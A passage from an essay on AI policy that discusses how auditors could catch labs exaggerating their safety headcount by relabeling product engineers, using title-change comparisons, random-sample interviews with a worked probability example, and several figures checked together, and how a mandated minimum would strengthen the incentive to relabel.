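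An auditor can also compare people's work before and after their titles change. If an engineer has the same manager, project and goals as last year, the new title means little. In the example above, this test would catch most of the 90.

The auditor can interview a random sample of the safety staff instead of everyone. If 90 of the lab's 200 reported safety staff are really product engineers, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include some of them. If only 20 are, the sample has only about an 11 percent chance of missing them all. Small audits are therefore better at catching large exaggerations than small ones. They work only if the auditor chooses the sample and can recognise safety work, which usually requires technical knowledge.

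Using several figures together also helps, because a lab can't easily improve them all by changing labels. Moving 90 product engineers into the safety total would not get the original team more compute or make its members less likely to leave. Outsiders would have reason to question a lab whose safety staff appeared to double while its refusals and attrition stayed high.

A required minimum gives labs the strongest reason to relabel other work as safety work, especially labs just below it. If labs published their figures with no minimum to meet, investors, recruits and the press would still put some pressure on them, but a lab could honestly report 5 percent without breaking the law. Officials could then learn how labs count safety work, and where their methods differ, before deciding whether to set a minimum.
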